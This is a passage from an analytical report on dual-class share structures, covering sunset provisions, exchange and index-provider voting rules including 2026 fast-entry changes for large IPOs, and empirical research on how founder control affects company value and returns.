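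Event-based and ownership-based sunsets don't remove a founder who is healthy, present and heavily invested but no longer good at the job, which is the case that worries Bebchuk and Kastiel most. Only a fixed date or a shareholder vote can end that founder's control. Fisch and Solomon would let companies and investors negotiate over sunsets, but the investors with the most reason to want one often have little influence at the IPO.

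### What happened when sunsets arrived

By 2018, CII had recorded only three companies whose time-based sunsets had taken effect: Groupon, MaxLinear and Texas Roadhouse. Some analysts expect equal voting to make a company easier to buy, but when Fisch and Solomon wrote, no company had been taken over after its sunset took effect.

Yelp went public in 2012 with a seven-year time limit on its super-voting shares and a 10% ownership threshold. The super-voting shares fell below the threshold in September 2016, and all Yelp shares then carried equal votes, about two and a half years before the time limit would have applied. The stock rose 2.6% that day while the wider market fell slightly. Zynga's shares rose 1.4% in 2018 when Pincus, who had stepped down as chief executive, voluntarily gave up his extra votes. Critics of founder control would predict a rise in both cases, but many stocks move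 that much on an ordinary day.

A founder can avoid an approaching sunset, as happened at the advertising-technology company The Trade Desk. Jeff Green, its founder and chief executive, held most of his votes through ten-vote shares, which would all convert if they fell below 10% of the company's stock. In 2020 the company asked shareholders to remove this threshold. Removing it let Green sell shares without risking conversion, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge* explains. A committee of independent directors and a majority of the shareholders unaffiliated with Green approved the change.

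A shareholder sued. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the court dismissed the case in 2022 because the company had obtained both approvals, which entitled it to the deferential business judgment rule. The judge acknowledged that the change might have been a bad deal for shareholders, but said the court could examine only the process.

In September 2025, The Trade Desk's shareholders voted to extend its dual-class structure. The next month, the biotechnology company Seer proposed extending its own by five years. Nasdaq told both companies that they might be breaking the Voting Rights Rule, which bars listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes. Seer dropped its plan. The Trade Desk went ahead and received a letter of reprimand, but Nasdaq let it keep the extension.

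### Should exchanges let companies extend a sunset?

In August 2026 Berger and colleagues argued that Nasdaq had misread its own rule. An extension doesn't change any shareholder's votes per share, and it isn't among the rule's examples of prohibited actions. Nasdaq had not objected when The Trade Desk removed its threshold in 2020. They added that many time limits will expire in the next few years, and that directors and shareholders should be free to decide whether to keep a structure that has worked. Berger's law firm advised Seer, and another author, Daniel Gallagher, is the chief legal officer of Robinhood, which has dual-class shares.

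Their reading is reasonable if an extension is compared with the votes shareholders have today, but much less so if it is compared with the votes the charter promised them. Suppose a founder owns 10 of 100 shares and has ten votes on each. Outside shareholders have 47.4% of the votes now and will have 90% when the time limit expires. An extension keeps them at 47.4%. The sunset was one of the terms on which they bought, and they may have paid more at the IPO because control was going to pass to them. The rule's list of examples is also not exhaustive, so the omission of extensions is only weak evidence that the rule allows them.

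The best argument for allowing extensions is that outside shareholders may want them. Fisch and Solomon use their argument about conflicts of interest against extension votes, but it also supports allowing extensions. If outside shareholders are biased towards taking control, their agreement to let the founder keep it is good evidence that they expect to benefit. A complete ban on extensions would override that choice and be stricter than CII's own proposal, which allows an extension if each class votes for it.

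Shareholders' agreement to an extension means less if the founder can put pressure on them. A vote on an extension alone is safer than the share exchanges of the 1980s, because nobody receives a separate reward for giving up votes. But the founder can create a similar problem by combining the extension with something shareholders want. If a move to another stock exchange is worth $5 a share to shareholders and an extension costs them $3, they will approve the two together, although they would have rejected the extension in a separate vote.

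Minerva Analytics reports that The Trade Desk and Wise, the British payments company, combined extensions with unrelated proposals, and it expects other companies to do the same. Wise's package included moving its main listing to the United States. The Trade Desk's included annual votes on executive pay and a right for its lead independent director to call meetings of the independent directors. Founders who could take their next idea to another company can also threaten to do so, which gives them a strong bargaining position even if the vote is fair.

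Berger and colleagues would repeal the exchange rule and leave such problems to state law, but state law no longer guarantees outside shareholders a separate vote. In 2020 The Trade Desk obtained approval from both a committee and its outside shareholders. Since 2025 a controller in Delaware has usually needed only one of the two, so once a committee had approved the charter amendment, the founder's own votes could pass it.

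Delaware's Supreme Court is now considering how much protection a committee provides, in a dispute over Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company. Its founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, want to issue non-voting shares, which would let them sell most of their stock without losing votes. Shareholders claim in two lawsuits that the founders could keep control with as little as 2% of the equity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). Such a plan can have the same effect as removing an ownership-based sunset if the charter's threshold counts only voting shares.

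In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked Cloudflare's plan, finding a reasonable chance that the independent committee had acted to appease the founders instead of serving the company (Law360, *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*). *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court* (Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, 2026) objects that the judge had found the directors independent and careful, and that bad faith in Delaware has always meant knowing misconduct. In November Cloudflare asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the plan (Cedar News, *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring*, 2026). If Cloudflare wins, a committee's approval will be very hard to challenge, and leaving extensions to state law will protect outside shareholders even less.

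Berger, Fisch and Solomon (2023), in *Extending Dual Class Stock*, suggested letting the IPO charter set the terms for any extension. Investors would then know the procedure before they bought, and an extension that followed it would not break a promise. But founders would write the procedure. An exchange could fix this by accepting an extension only if the outside shareholders approve it in a separate vote that gives each share one vote and is not tied to anything else.

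## Can index providers discipline companies with unequal votes?

American exchanges let founders divide the votes as they like before an IPO, so investors who object have turned to index providers. These firms decide which shares belong to the indexes that passive funds copy. In 2017, two of the largest, S&P Dow Jones Indices and FTSE Russell, began to exclude some companies with unequal votes. S&P dropped its ban in 2023. FTSE Russell still requires public shareholders to hold a minimum share of the votes, but the minimum is low, and in 2026 the firm loosened it for very large new listings.

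### Why index membership is worth money

An index fund buys each stock in its index in proportion to the stock's weight, which usually depends on the value of the company's free float, the shares that outside investors can trade. Suppose the free float of all companies in an index is worth $50 trillion, and funds that copy the index own $5 trillion of it, or 10%. When a company with a free float of $20 billion joins, those funds must buy about $2 billion of its stock, regardless of its price or voting rights. If the index provider keeps the company out, other investors have to buy that stock, and they may want a lower price.

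Investors benchmark about $12.2 trillion to Russell's US indexes, according to FTSE Russell (2026), although that figure includes money run by active managers who only measure their performance against an index. Products that track the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

If exclusion from an index lowers a company's share price, a founder who keeps unequal votes loses money only in proportion to their stake. Exclusion is therefore weakest against founders with small stakes, the group that most concerns critics of dual-class shares.

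Index funds cannot sell a company's stock while it stays in the index, so voting is one of the few ways they can respond if insiders misuse their power. Hirst and Kastiel, in *Indexes, Delegated Management, and Corporate Governance*, argue that investors turned to index providers because the SEC, the states and the exchanges had failed them. All three face competitive pressure to please corporate insiders, whereas index providers earn much of their money from investors. But fund managers usually care most that an index matches the market, and an index that leaves out large companies matches it less closely.

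### S&P's ban and its reversal

Snap's IPO of non-voting shares in March 2017 helped push index providers to decide whether to admit companies with unequal votes, according to the law firm Skadden (2017). That July, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2017) announced that it would add no more companies with multiple share classes to the S&P Composite 1500, which consists of the S&P 500 and two indexes of smaller companies. Existing members could stay. S&P also left its broadest indexes open to all companies, because it held that governance should not affect which companies belong in an index of everything investors can buy.

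The ban was poorly targeted because it depended on the number of share classes rather than on how the votes were divided. As Golden, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) point out in *S&P Dow Jones Reverses Course on Index Eligibility*, it also excluded UP-C companies (listed corporations that sit on top of a partnership) even when they gave public investors equal votes. Existing members such as Alphabet and Facebook kept their places with their founders' votes intact, so they had nothing to gain from changing their structure.

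On 17 April 2023, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) made companies with multiple share classes eligible again, briefly citing feedback from a consultation and changes in markets and investor sentiment. The Council of Institutional Investors opposed the reversal, according to Chief Investment Officer's *CII Opposes Admitting Dual-Class Stock to S&P Indexes*. Analysts expected the share price of Blackstone, an investment firm then worth about $100 billion, to rise if it joined the S&P 500 and index funds had to buy its shares.

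### FTSE Russell's 5% hurdle

Since September 2017, FTSE Russell has required a company from a developed market to have more than 5% of its votes in public hands to enter its standard indexes. Only votes attached to free-float shares count as public, but the total includes the votes on every class of stock, listed or not.

FTSE Russell's *Minimum voting rights hurdle* (2023) gives the example of a company with 100 million listed shares, each with one vote, of which 65% are in free float. Insiders hold another 300 million unlisted shares with ten votes each. The public has 65 million votes, and the total is 100 million plus 3 billion, so the public's portion is

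65 million / 3,100 million = 2.097%

The company fails, and would fail even if all its listed shares were in free float, because they carry only 100 million votes, 3.2% of the total. For it to pass, the insiders would have to give up some of their extra votes. If they sold 63 million of their shares to the public, and each share converted to one vote on sale, the public would have 128 million of 2,533 million votes, or 5.05%.

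Most dual-class companies easily meet FTSE's 5% minimum for votes in public hands. If a founder holds only ten-vote shares and the public holds all the one-vote shares, the company passes once the public owns about 34.5% of the equity. The founder can still have almost 95% of the votes. Hong Kong and Singapore reserve twice as much, 10% of the votes, for ordinary shareholders, but don't require their shares to be in free float. The FTSE rule mainly affects companies that sell non-voting stock, as Snap did, or that float a small part of their equity. About 35 companies in the indexes would have had to give the public more votes to stay.

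Those companies had five years to comply. FTSE Russell now checks its members every June and removes any that fail, so a company cannot secure permanent membership by joining before a rule changes, which was possible at S&P. Companies from emerging markets are exempt.

### MSCI's plan to weight companies by votes

MSCI considered a more ambitious design. It first proposed to exclude non-voting shares from companies where the public had less than 25% of the votes, then widened its review to all unequal voting. MSCI (2018) also stopped adding companies with unequal votes to several indexes while it consulted. MSCI's *Consultation on the Treatment of Unequal Voting Structures* (2018) proposed to keep these companies in its indexes but give them less weight. For each class of listed stock, MSCI would have calculated

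adjusted free float = free float of the class × (public's share of the votes / public's share of the equity)

and used the lower of the adjusted and the ordinary free float. In September 2017 the public owned 81.6% of Facebook but had 30.7% of the votes. The ratio is 0.376, and all of Facebook's listed shares were in free float, so the index would have counted only about 38% of their value. Facebook's value for index purposes would have dropped from $407 billion to $155 billion, and Alphabet's would have dropped by $321 billion. Of the 253 shares with unequal votes in MSCI's main global index, 204 would have lost weight and 12, which MSCI treated as giving the public no votes, would have left.

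This formula gives founders a better incentive than a 5% threshold. A company that raises the public's share of the votes from 6% to 30% gains nothing under FTSE Russell's rule, but under MSCI's plan its index weight would have risen fivefold if the public's share of the equity stayed the same. The plan would also have applied to existing index members after a three-year grace period.

Ninian (2018), writing for the Investment Association, a trade body for British fund managers, supported MSCI's plan as pragmatic. Grabar, McLaughlin and Julson Barahona (2018), lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, opposed it in *Cleary Comments on MSCI's Consultation on the Treatment of Unequal Voting Structures*. They argued that the make-up of a broad index should not be used to settle how votes relate to ownership, and stressed the effect on Latin America, where dual-class structures are more common than in the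 United States. MSCI's simulation supports their concern about the region, since funds would have had to replace 21% of their Brazilian holdings and 23% of their Mexican ones, compared with 4.5% of their American ones.

On 30 October 2018 MSCI dropped the plan for its main indexes. It reported "overwhelming support" for one share, one vote, but investors disagreed about whether indexes should enforce it. MSCI decided that its main indexes should reflect everything investors can buy, and promised a separate series that took voting rights into account. A separate series puts pressure on founders only if a lot of money moves into it, because funds that follow the main indexes still buy the same shares.

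### Did exclusion change what companies did?

*Corporate Governance by Index Exclusion* (Hirst and Kastiel, 2019), the main study of these rules, concluded that their power to prevent dual-class structures was "likely to be limited, but not zero." Later listings fit that prediction. Lyft, Pinterest and Zoom went public with unequal votes in 2019, as did Airbnb, the largest IPO of 2020, although the rules at the time barred all four from the S&P 500. Three months after the ban, Wilson Sonsini's *The Continuing Support for Dual-Class Stock by Companies and Investors* (2017) had already described reports of the structure's demise as exaggerated.

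These cases cannot show how many other founders accepted equal votes because of the ban. When S&P lifted it, Davis Polk reported that about 90% of the companies in its latest IPO survey had a single class of stock, which might suggest some deterrence. But in Ritter's count of American IPOs, which covers different companies, the proportion with dual-class shares roughly doubled from 2024, the first full year after the ban, to 2025. If the ban had been holding many founders back, the increase should probably have come sooner. With so few IPOs in some years, the figures are consistent with a small effect or none.

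The evidence from share prices is also weak. Snap's stock fell more than 8% around S&P's announcement in 2017, but insiders became free to sell their shares at about the same time, which could explain the whole fall.

Airbnb's case suggests why the threat of exclusion was weak. Airbnb became eligible for the S&P 500 without changing its voting structure, 28 months after its IPO. A founder who gives up super-voting shares at the IPO can almost never get them back, because the Voting Rights Rule forbids it, but an index provider can lift an exclusion at any time. A founder is therefore better off keeping the shares and waiting, unless the company needs the index funds' money immediately.

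### Returns and the role of private regulators

Winden and Baker object that excluding dual-class companies from indexes deprives index investors of returns and gives private firms a regulator's role. The loss depends on how the excluded companies perform. IAS Plus' *Dual-Class Structures* summarizes a study in which founding families controlled 89% of the dual-class companies sampled, and these family firms earned 3.5 percentage points a year more than the benchmark. If companies like these made up 2% of the market, leaving them out would lower an index fund's return by about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is small but comparable to the fees of the cheapest index funds. The study attributes the extra return to the risk of holding shares with little voting power, so an investor who gives up the return also avoids the risk.

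Sharfman broadens this objection on Oxford Law Blogs, arguing that exclusion makes the index less useful to investors. Someone who buys a market index usually wants the market, and can buy a different fund if they dislike unequal votes. This argument is strong against removing a company the size of Facebook but weaker against exclusions from the S&P 500, where a committee chooses the members and already rejects companies for lack of profit. *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell*, by FTSE Russell staff members Yoshimoto and McCarthy, includes minimum voting rights among the design questions that have no right or wrong answer.

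The concern about private regulators is harder to dismiss. S&P imposed a rule that affected founders across the country and withdrew it less than six years later, and lawmakers voted on neither decision. But public regulators, to whom some investors urged MSCI to leave the matter, had already declined to act.

Ahn, Fisch and colleagues propose letting investors choose whether to hold dual-class companies only in their early years. They built an index of these companies with "synthetic sunsets," which limit how long it holds each one after its IPO, to capture the value they find in that period. Investors who trust founders only for a time could buy a fund based on the index. Companies would not have to change their charters, and investors would keep access to the wider market. However, such a fund would have to become very large before it affected founders' choices.

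### The 2026 rush to admit very large companies

In 2026 several index providers made entry to their indexes faster to prepare for the expected IPOs of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Leaving out a company of this size for months could make an index a poor guide to the market, which is a problem for the funds that track it.

Nasdaq acted first, with changes to the Nasdaq-100 that took effect on 1 May. A new company can now join after 15 trading days if its total market value would place it among the 40 largest members, according to Nasdaq's *Index Methodology Change Log* (2026). Nasdaq (2026) also dropped its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be in free float. Instead, it weights a low-float company at three times its float, after first proposing five times. A company with 4% of its shares in public hands therefore counts at 12% of its total market value. If funds that track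 the index own 2% of the index's total value, they must buy 6% of this company's tradable shares.

Nasdaq calls the new weighting more conservative than the old method, which counted every member at its full listed value. It is more conservative for a company with a 15% float, whose weight falls by more than half, but less so for one with a 4% float, which the old rule excluded. None of the changes concerned voting rights, which are not a criterion for the Nasdaq-100.

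FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026) announced on 26 May that large IPOs could enter the Russell US indexes after five trading days. FTSE Russell had also asked whether to relax its two 5% minimums, for free float and for public votes. Responses were mixed, and many respondents stressed the importance of votes. It settled on a grace period for companies that fall short of either minimum because of lock-ups, the agreements that stop insiders from selling for some months after an IPO. Such a company may enter if the end of its lock-ups will bring it above the minimum within 12 months.

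Whether a company can meet that condition depends on who holds the locked-up shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 40 with ten votes each, employees and early investors own 56 with one vote each, and the public owns 4, also with one vote each. The public has 4 of 460 votes, or 0.9%. Once the 56 shares are free to trade, the public's total rises to 60 of 460, or 13%. But if the founder owned 80 shares and the employees and early investors owned 16, the public would have at most 20 of 820 votes, or 2.4%, however long FTSE Russell waited.

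FTSE Russell has kept its minimums at 5%, and Yoshimoto and McCarthy write that it "made no changes" to them. But it now admits companies that would previously have failed the minimums on the day of entry.

On 4 June, by contrast, S&P Dow Jones Indices rejected three changes that would have loosened the S&P 500's entry rules. In April S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) had asked whether to admit new companies after six months instead of 12, and whether to exempt the very largest from the profit test and the 10% minimum float. A company must still have traded for a year and made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. Axios' *Surprise! S&P will not change its rules to get SpaceX in early* noted that this would keep SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI out of the index for at least a year after listing.

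The refusal was unrelated to voting rights, which S&P's consultation did not mention, and companies with unequal votes have been eligible since 2023. SpaceX would have failed the same tests with one vote per share, and it can join with its present structure once it has traded for a year, earned a profit and floated enough stock. S&P also relaxed the float rule for its total-market indexes. A company with less than 10% of its shares publicly held can now enter those indexes if its float is worth at least a tenth as much as the 100th-largest company. That threshold was about $11 billion at the end of 2025.

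After listing in June, SpaceX joined the Russell 1000 in about a week and the Nasdaq-100 in less than a month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). Anthropic began trading on 19 November. MSCI scheduled its addition for 1 December (EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026)), and it will enter the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December (MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026)). Anthropic's entry to the Russell indexes was slower than SpaceX's because it listed so close to their December review.

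| Index | Test of voting rights | Earliest entry for a very large IPO | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell 1000 | More than 5% in public hands, with up to 12 months' grace for lock-ups | After 5 trading days | Joined in June 2026 | Expected after the close on 11 December 2026 |
| Nasdaq-100 | None | After 15 trading days | Joined within a month of listing | Due on 21 December 2026 |
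| S&P 500 | None since April 2023 | After 12 months | No earlier than June 2027 | No earlier than November 2027 |

Before Anthropic's IPO, the bank Berenberg estimated that funds following the major indexes could buy more than $19 billion of its stock in the first month, and the research firm Intropic put such purchases at 29% of the shares on offer. Index funds were thus a major source of demand for a company whose founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single share. FTSE Russell's voting-rights hurdle doesn't prevent this arrangement, because the other holders have 49.9% of the votes and the company passes once a little over a tenth of those are in free float.

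### The pension funds' warning

On 10 June, four officials responsible for more than $600 billion in public pension money in New York State, New York City, Illinois and Maryland asked FTSE Russell to reconsider. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell* (2026) warns of "a race to the bottom," in which each provider that relaxes its standards makes it easier for the next to follow. The officials objected that the companies with the smallest floats and the weakest public voting rights would enter the indexes fastest, and that index funds would have to buy the shares while the underwriters could still legally support the price.

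The officials also asked what FTSE Russell would do if the end of lock-ups alone could never bring a company's public votes to 5%. Under the rule as written, such a company should not qualify. They asked whether FTSE Russell would expel a company that missed the 12-month deadline. Its older rules call for removal at the next June review, but the May announcement set out no procedure for fast entrants. SpaceX can probably meet the 5% minimum. The letter puts Elon Musk's expected share of the votes at about 80%, so only a little over a quarter of the remaining votes need to be in free float.

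The letter also alleges a conflict of interest, because FTSE Russell's parent, the London Stock Exchange Group, sells data and other services and gains from attracting large American listings. The same allegation is stronger against Nasdaq, which earns fees from the companies listed on its exchange and decides which of them enter the Nasdaq-100. MarketWatch notes that the prospect of joining the index has led some companies to move their listings to Nasdaq.

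FTSE Russell argues in its defence that an index of the American market should contain its largest companies. It adds that its FTSE 100 index has had a fast-entry rule since 1984, and that it weights companies by free float, so funds buy little of a company that floats only a small share of its stock. These are reasonable arguments for fast entry, but they do not explain why a company should enter before it meets the voting test. FTSE Russell could still have required companies to pass that test on the day of entry and let those that failed join at a later review.

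S&P's refusal shows that a provider can keep its rules when rivals relax theirs, although S&P risked less than a smaller competitor would have because the S&P 500 is so widely used. Providers had mostly backed away from restricting unequal votes before 2026. MSCI had left its main indexes unchanged in 2018 and S&P had lifted its ban in 2023, so among these providers only FTSE Russell still had a voting test to relax.

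## Does founder control make companies worth more or less?

Economists have not settled whether founder control raises or lowers a company's value. The best-designed studies suggest that unequal votes add value at first and that the gain disappears within about ten years. Older studies linked a wide gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership to lower value, but the cause may be insiders owning too little stock rather than having too many votes. Dual-class technology companies have earned unusually high returns for their shareholders, but high returns can result from a low starting share price, so they don't show whether founder control adds value.

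### Why a plain comparison misleads

Most of these studies measure value with Tobin's *q*, roughly the market value of a company divided by the book value of its assets. A company with $1 billion of assets that investors value at $3 billion has a *q* of 3. Because companies choose their own voting structures, comparing the average *q* of dual-class companies with that of companies with equal votes (single-class companies) mixes the effect of the votes with other differences between the two groups.

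Suppose that, with equal votes, a company with an admired founder would have a *q* of 3 and an ordinary company would have a *q* of 2. Unequal votes lower *q* by 0.2 at either company, but only admired founders have the bargaining power to get them. The dual-class companies will then have a *q* of 2.8 and the others 2, so unequal votes will appear to add 0.8 when they actually subtract 0.2. This bias has probably become worse. De Fontenay argues that abundant private capital has let companies put off going public, giving founders extraordinary leverage over investors.

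The bias can also make unequal votes look worse than they are. In the 1990s, many dual-class companies were older family businesses, often in the media, and these may have had a low *q* for reasons unrelated to voting. The companies that have adopted dual-class shares more recently are mostly young technology companies, so studies of different decades can disagree even if the effect of unequal votes never changed.

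Single-class companies also leave the stock market more often than dual-class ones. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, looked at companies that were in their data three years after listing. Ten years later, 19.5% of the single-class companies had left the market, compared with 12.3% of the dual-class ones. If buyers tend to acquire the best single-class companies, the remaining ones will make dual-class companies look better than they are.

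### What goes with a wide wedge

In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. Insiders (officers and directors) held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. In the simplest regressions, a company's *q* was higher when insiders owned more of the equity and lower when they had more of the votes.

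To correct for selection, Gompers and colleagues looked for traits that make a company more likely to have unequal votes but don't affect its value in any other way. One was whether the company bore a person's name. With this correction, the apparent harm from votes lost almost all its statistical significance, while the apparent benefit of equity mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira, whose 2026 paper also reviews the research on value, object that such a name usually points to a founder or family, and other studies link founders and families directly to value.

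A separate analysis covered companies where insiders had a majority of the votes but a minority of the equity. Insiders controlled all of these companies, so the main difference between them was how much stock the insiders owned. Value rose with the insiders' stake in three of five corrected tests, though the correction was statistically weak. If this result is right, a rule that made founders keep a larger stake would raise value more than one that cut a founder's share of the votes from 70% to 55%.

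Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, used the same list to study how insiders might cost other shareholders money. In their main sample of 503 companies from 1995 to 2003, insiders held on average 66.8% of the votes and 39.4% of the equity. For each company, the researchers divided the insiders' share of the votes by their share of the equity and looked at what was associated with a higher ratio.

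In one test, Masulis and colleagues looked at cash, which managers can easily waste. They compared each year's change in a company's cash with its stock return minus its industry's return. For each one-point rise in the ratio of voting share to equity share, an extra dollar of cash was worth about four cents less to outside shareholders. If two founders each have 60% of the votes, but one has 40% of the equity and the other has 20%, their ratios are 1.5 and 3. An extra $1 billion of cash would then be worth about $55 million less to outside shareholders at the second company. The estimate is imprecise, since a result at least this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the ratio made no difference.

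A higher ratio was also associated with decisions that investors disliked. When companies with a higher ratio announced an acquisition, their publicly held stock did worse, and they were less likely to abandon deals that the market had judged bad. They paid their chief executives more, other things equal, and their large increases in capital spending added less to shareholder value. All these patterns were stronger where insiders had more than half the votes.

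The acquisition results are more persuasive than a low *q* would be, because a stock's movement around an announcement has fewer possible explanations. But companies with a high ratio may differ in other ways, and Adams and Ferreira regard the evidence as mostly correlational. The ratio also cannot separate the effect of votes from the effect of equity. The two founders in the example have the same voting power, and their ratios differ only because they own different amounts of stock.

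### Value as companies age

If Bebchuk and Kastiel's case for time limits is right, founder control should help a young company and harm an old one. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) tested this in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, using American companies that went public between 1980 and 2019. They paired each dual-class company with a single-class one in the same industry that had similar assets and profits before its IPO. Adams and Ferreira, summarizing the published results, report 563 pairs. At the end of the IPO year, the dual-class companies had an average *q* of 3.20 and the single-class ones 2.81, a premium of 14%. Some premium remained through the sixth year, but from the seventh year on, the dual-class companies' *q* was about 0.2 lower than that of the single-class ones.

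Only dual-class companies with a founder under 49 in a top post had the early premium, a large one of about 0.7. Over the first eight years, the average wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points as insiders' stakes shrank. The later discount occurred mainly at companies where the wedge had widened. Both findings fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument.

These findings could also reflect investor enthusiasm. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that the companies investors want most may get both a high price and unequal votes. The premium would then fade with the enthusiasm, even if the votes had no effect. The researchers found no difference in later sales growth between dual-class and single-class companies. This counts against the idea that dual-class companies had better prospects, but investors may still have been too excited about them.

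Kim and Michaely found a similar decline among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Across all ages, dual-class and single-class companies did not differ significantly in value. In the first 12 years after listing, dual-class companies had a *q* about 0.20 higher than comparable single-class ones. Their *q* then fell by about 0.22 more than that of single-class companies, which left the two groups almost equal.

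Kim and Michaely also compared pairs of companies that had about the same *q* at the IPO, so that a high starting point could not explain a later fall. The dual-class companies' *q* still fell by 0.42 more, although this estimate was only marginally significant. This makes fading enthusiasm a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences between the companies that investors could not yet see at the IPO.

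The two studies disagree about older dual-class companies. If these companies trade at a discount, as Cremers and colleagues found, ending the founder's extra votes might raise their value. If they only lose their early premium, as Kim and Michaely found, the average company would gain little from the change.

### What happened when companies changed their votes

None of these comparisons can show that unequal votes caused the difference in value. Studies of companies that switch share structures provide better evidence, because they compare the same company before and after the switch.

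In August 2026 Kim and Michaely, joined by Doron Levit, replaced their 2019 paper with *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*. They identified about 230 American companies that switched from equal to unequal votes between 1971 and 2022, and about 350 that switched the other way. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in *q* at a company that switched with the change over the same period at companies that did not. If *q* rises from 2.0 to 2.3 at the company that switched and from 2.0 to 2.1 at the others, the estimated effect of switching is 0.2.

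In the year a company adopted unequal votes, its *q* rose by 0.21 relative to companies that kept equal votes. Most of the gain lasted five years, but it had almost disappeared by the tenth. The two groups had moved in parallel before the switch, so the gain did not continue an earlier trend. It was concentrated in industries where a founder's work is hard to use at another company, as the economists' theory predicts. A second test, based on the early 1980s, when the NYSE and other exchanges had different rules on unequal votes, found a rise of similar size.

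This is the strongest causal evidence that unequal votes can add value, but founders choose when to switch, and one might ask for extra votes just before a promising product is ready. If outsiders learn about the product over the following months, *q* will rise for a reason unrelated to voting. The evidence also comes from companies that were already public, and the exchanges have barred almost all such switches since 1994. In Kim and Michaely's earlier paper, the announcements clustered between 1983 and 1987, when hostile takeovers were at their height. Protection from a takeover may have been worth more to those companies than it is to a founder-led company that lists today.

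Other work on the same kind of switch found smaller effects. Adams and Ferreira report that a study of 142 switches to unequal votes between 1978 and 1998 (Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka, 2012) found little average change in stock prices when companies announced the switch, and no significant change in *q* afterwards. A company's age may explain part of the disagreement. In the 2026 paper, stocks of companies up to 12 years old rose an average of 2.9% more than the market on such news. The reaction at older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, or slightly negative.

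The evidence on giving up unequal votes is harder to interpret. Kim and Michaely reported in 2019 that the stock of mature companies rose by 4.4% when the companies announced a return to equal votes. But in the 2026 paper, *q* fell at first after such a change and later recovered. Both results can be true because the 2026 average includes younger companies. The 2019 result would support making founders of mature companies give up their extra votes, while the 2026 result would suggest caution.

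The 2026 paper also found that *q* did not fall at companies with a sunset provision. This fits its argument that a deadline makes founders work less hard, which would leave less value to lose when control ends. A simpler possibility is that investors expected the change, so the share price already reflected it.

The closest thing to a test of a legal ban comes from Belgium, where parliament abolished unequal votes in 1934. Dual-class companies had made up half of the stock market's value in 1930. Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted unequal votes after their founding, and fell slightly at those that had started with them. No individual company chose the ban, so selection is less of a problem here than in the American studies. But the ban affected all the companies at once, and other news at the time could have moved their prices together.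 Adams and Ferreira point out that the statistical tests do not account for this.

Adams and Ferreira conclude, as they did in 2008, that research on the value of dual-class shares is inconclusive. They discuss Kim and Michaely's 2019 paper but not its replacement. The new results strengthen the case that unequal votes can help a young company, but provide much less evidence about what would happen if a law removed those votes from an old one.

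### How high returns and low valuations can coexist

A dual-class company can have a lower valuation than a company with equal votes and still give investors a higher return, because valuation is the price they pay and return is what they earn on that price. Suppose investors expect a share of either company to be worth $120 in three years. They accept a return of 10% a year from the company with equal votes, so they pay about $90 a share. They want 12% from the dual-class company because its founder might use control against them, so they pay about $85. If both shares reach $120, investors will have earned about 12% a year on the dual-class share and 10% on the other.

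Shares with a low valuation can still earn ordinary returns. If investors know roughly how much a founder will take from the company, they pay that much less at the IPO and then earn about the same as they would elsewhere. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) found this pattern among 2,622 American IPOs from 1990 to 1998. The 253 dual-class companies had lower prices relative to their earnings, but their later returns were not abnormally low. Gompers and colleagues also found no reliable difference in returns. When investors price shares this way, founders pay for their control by selling shares for less, so ordinary returns do not show that the control is harmless.

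Ritter has calculated returns for 9,253 American IPOs from 1980 to 2024. He measures each stock's return from the closing price on its first day of trading until three years later, or until it leaves the market or the data end, if that is sooner. He then subtracts the return on an established company with a similar size and ratio of book value to market value.

| Type of IPO | Companies | Average three-year return | Compared with similar companies |
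|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Dual-class companies did 21 points better than single-class ones in technology, but only 1.7 points better elsewhere. If unequal votes were good for shareholders in general, the gap outside technology would probably be larger. Either founder control is especially useful in technology, or the most promising technology founders are the ones who get it.

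Compensation for risk could explain part of the technology gap. A study by Anderson and colleagues (2023), which Adams and Ferreira review, found that dual-class companies controlled by a founding family returned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than single-class companies without a controlling family. Over three years this comes to nearly eight points, well short of the 21-point gap. Dual-class companies without family control had no extra return, and single-class family companies had a smaller one, so the family may matter more than the share structure. Low starting prices probably don't explain the rest of the gap, because young dual-class companies tend to have high valuations.

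A few enormous successes could explain much of the 18.6-point advantage. A stock can lose at most 100% but can gain many times that. If one of the 309 companies beats its comparison company by 1,000 points, it raises the group's average by more than three points, so six such companies would be enough to produce the whole advantage. Ritter reports averages without medians or margins of error, so the typical company may have done much worse than the average.

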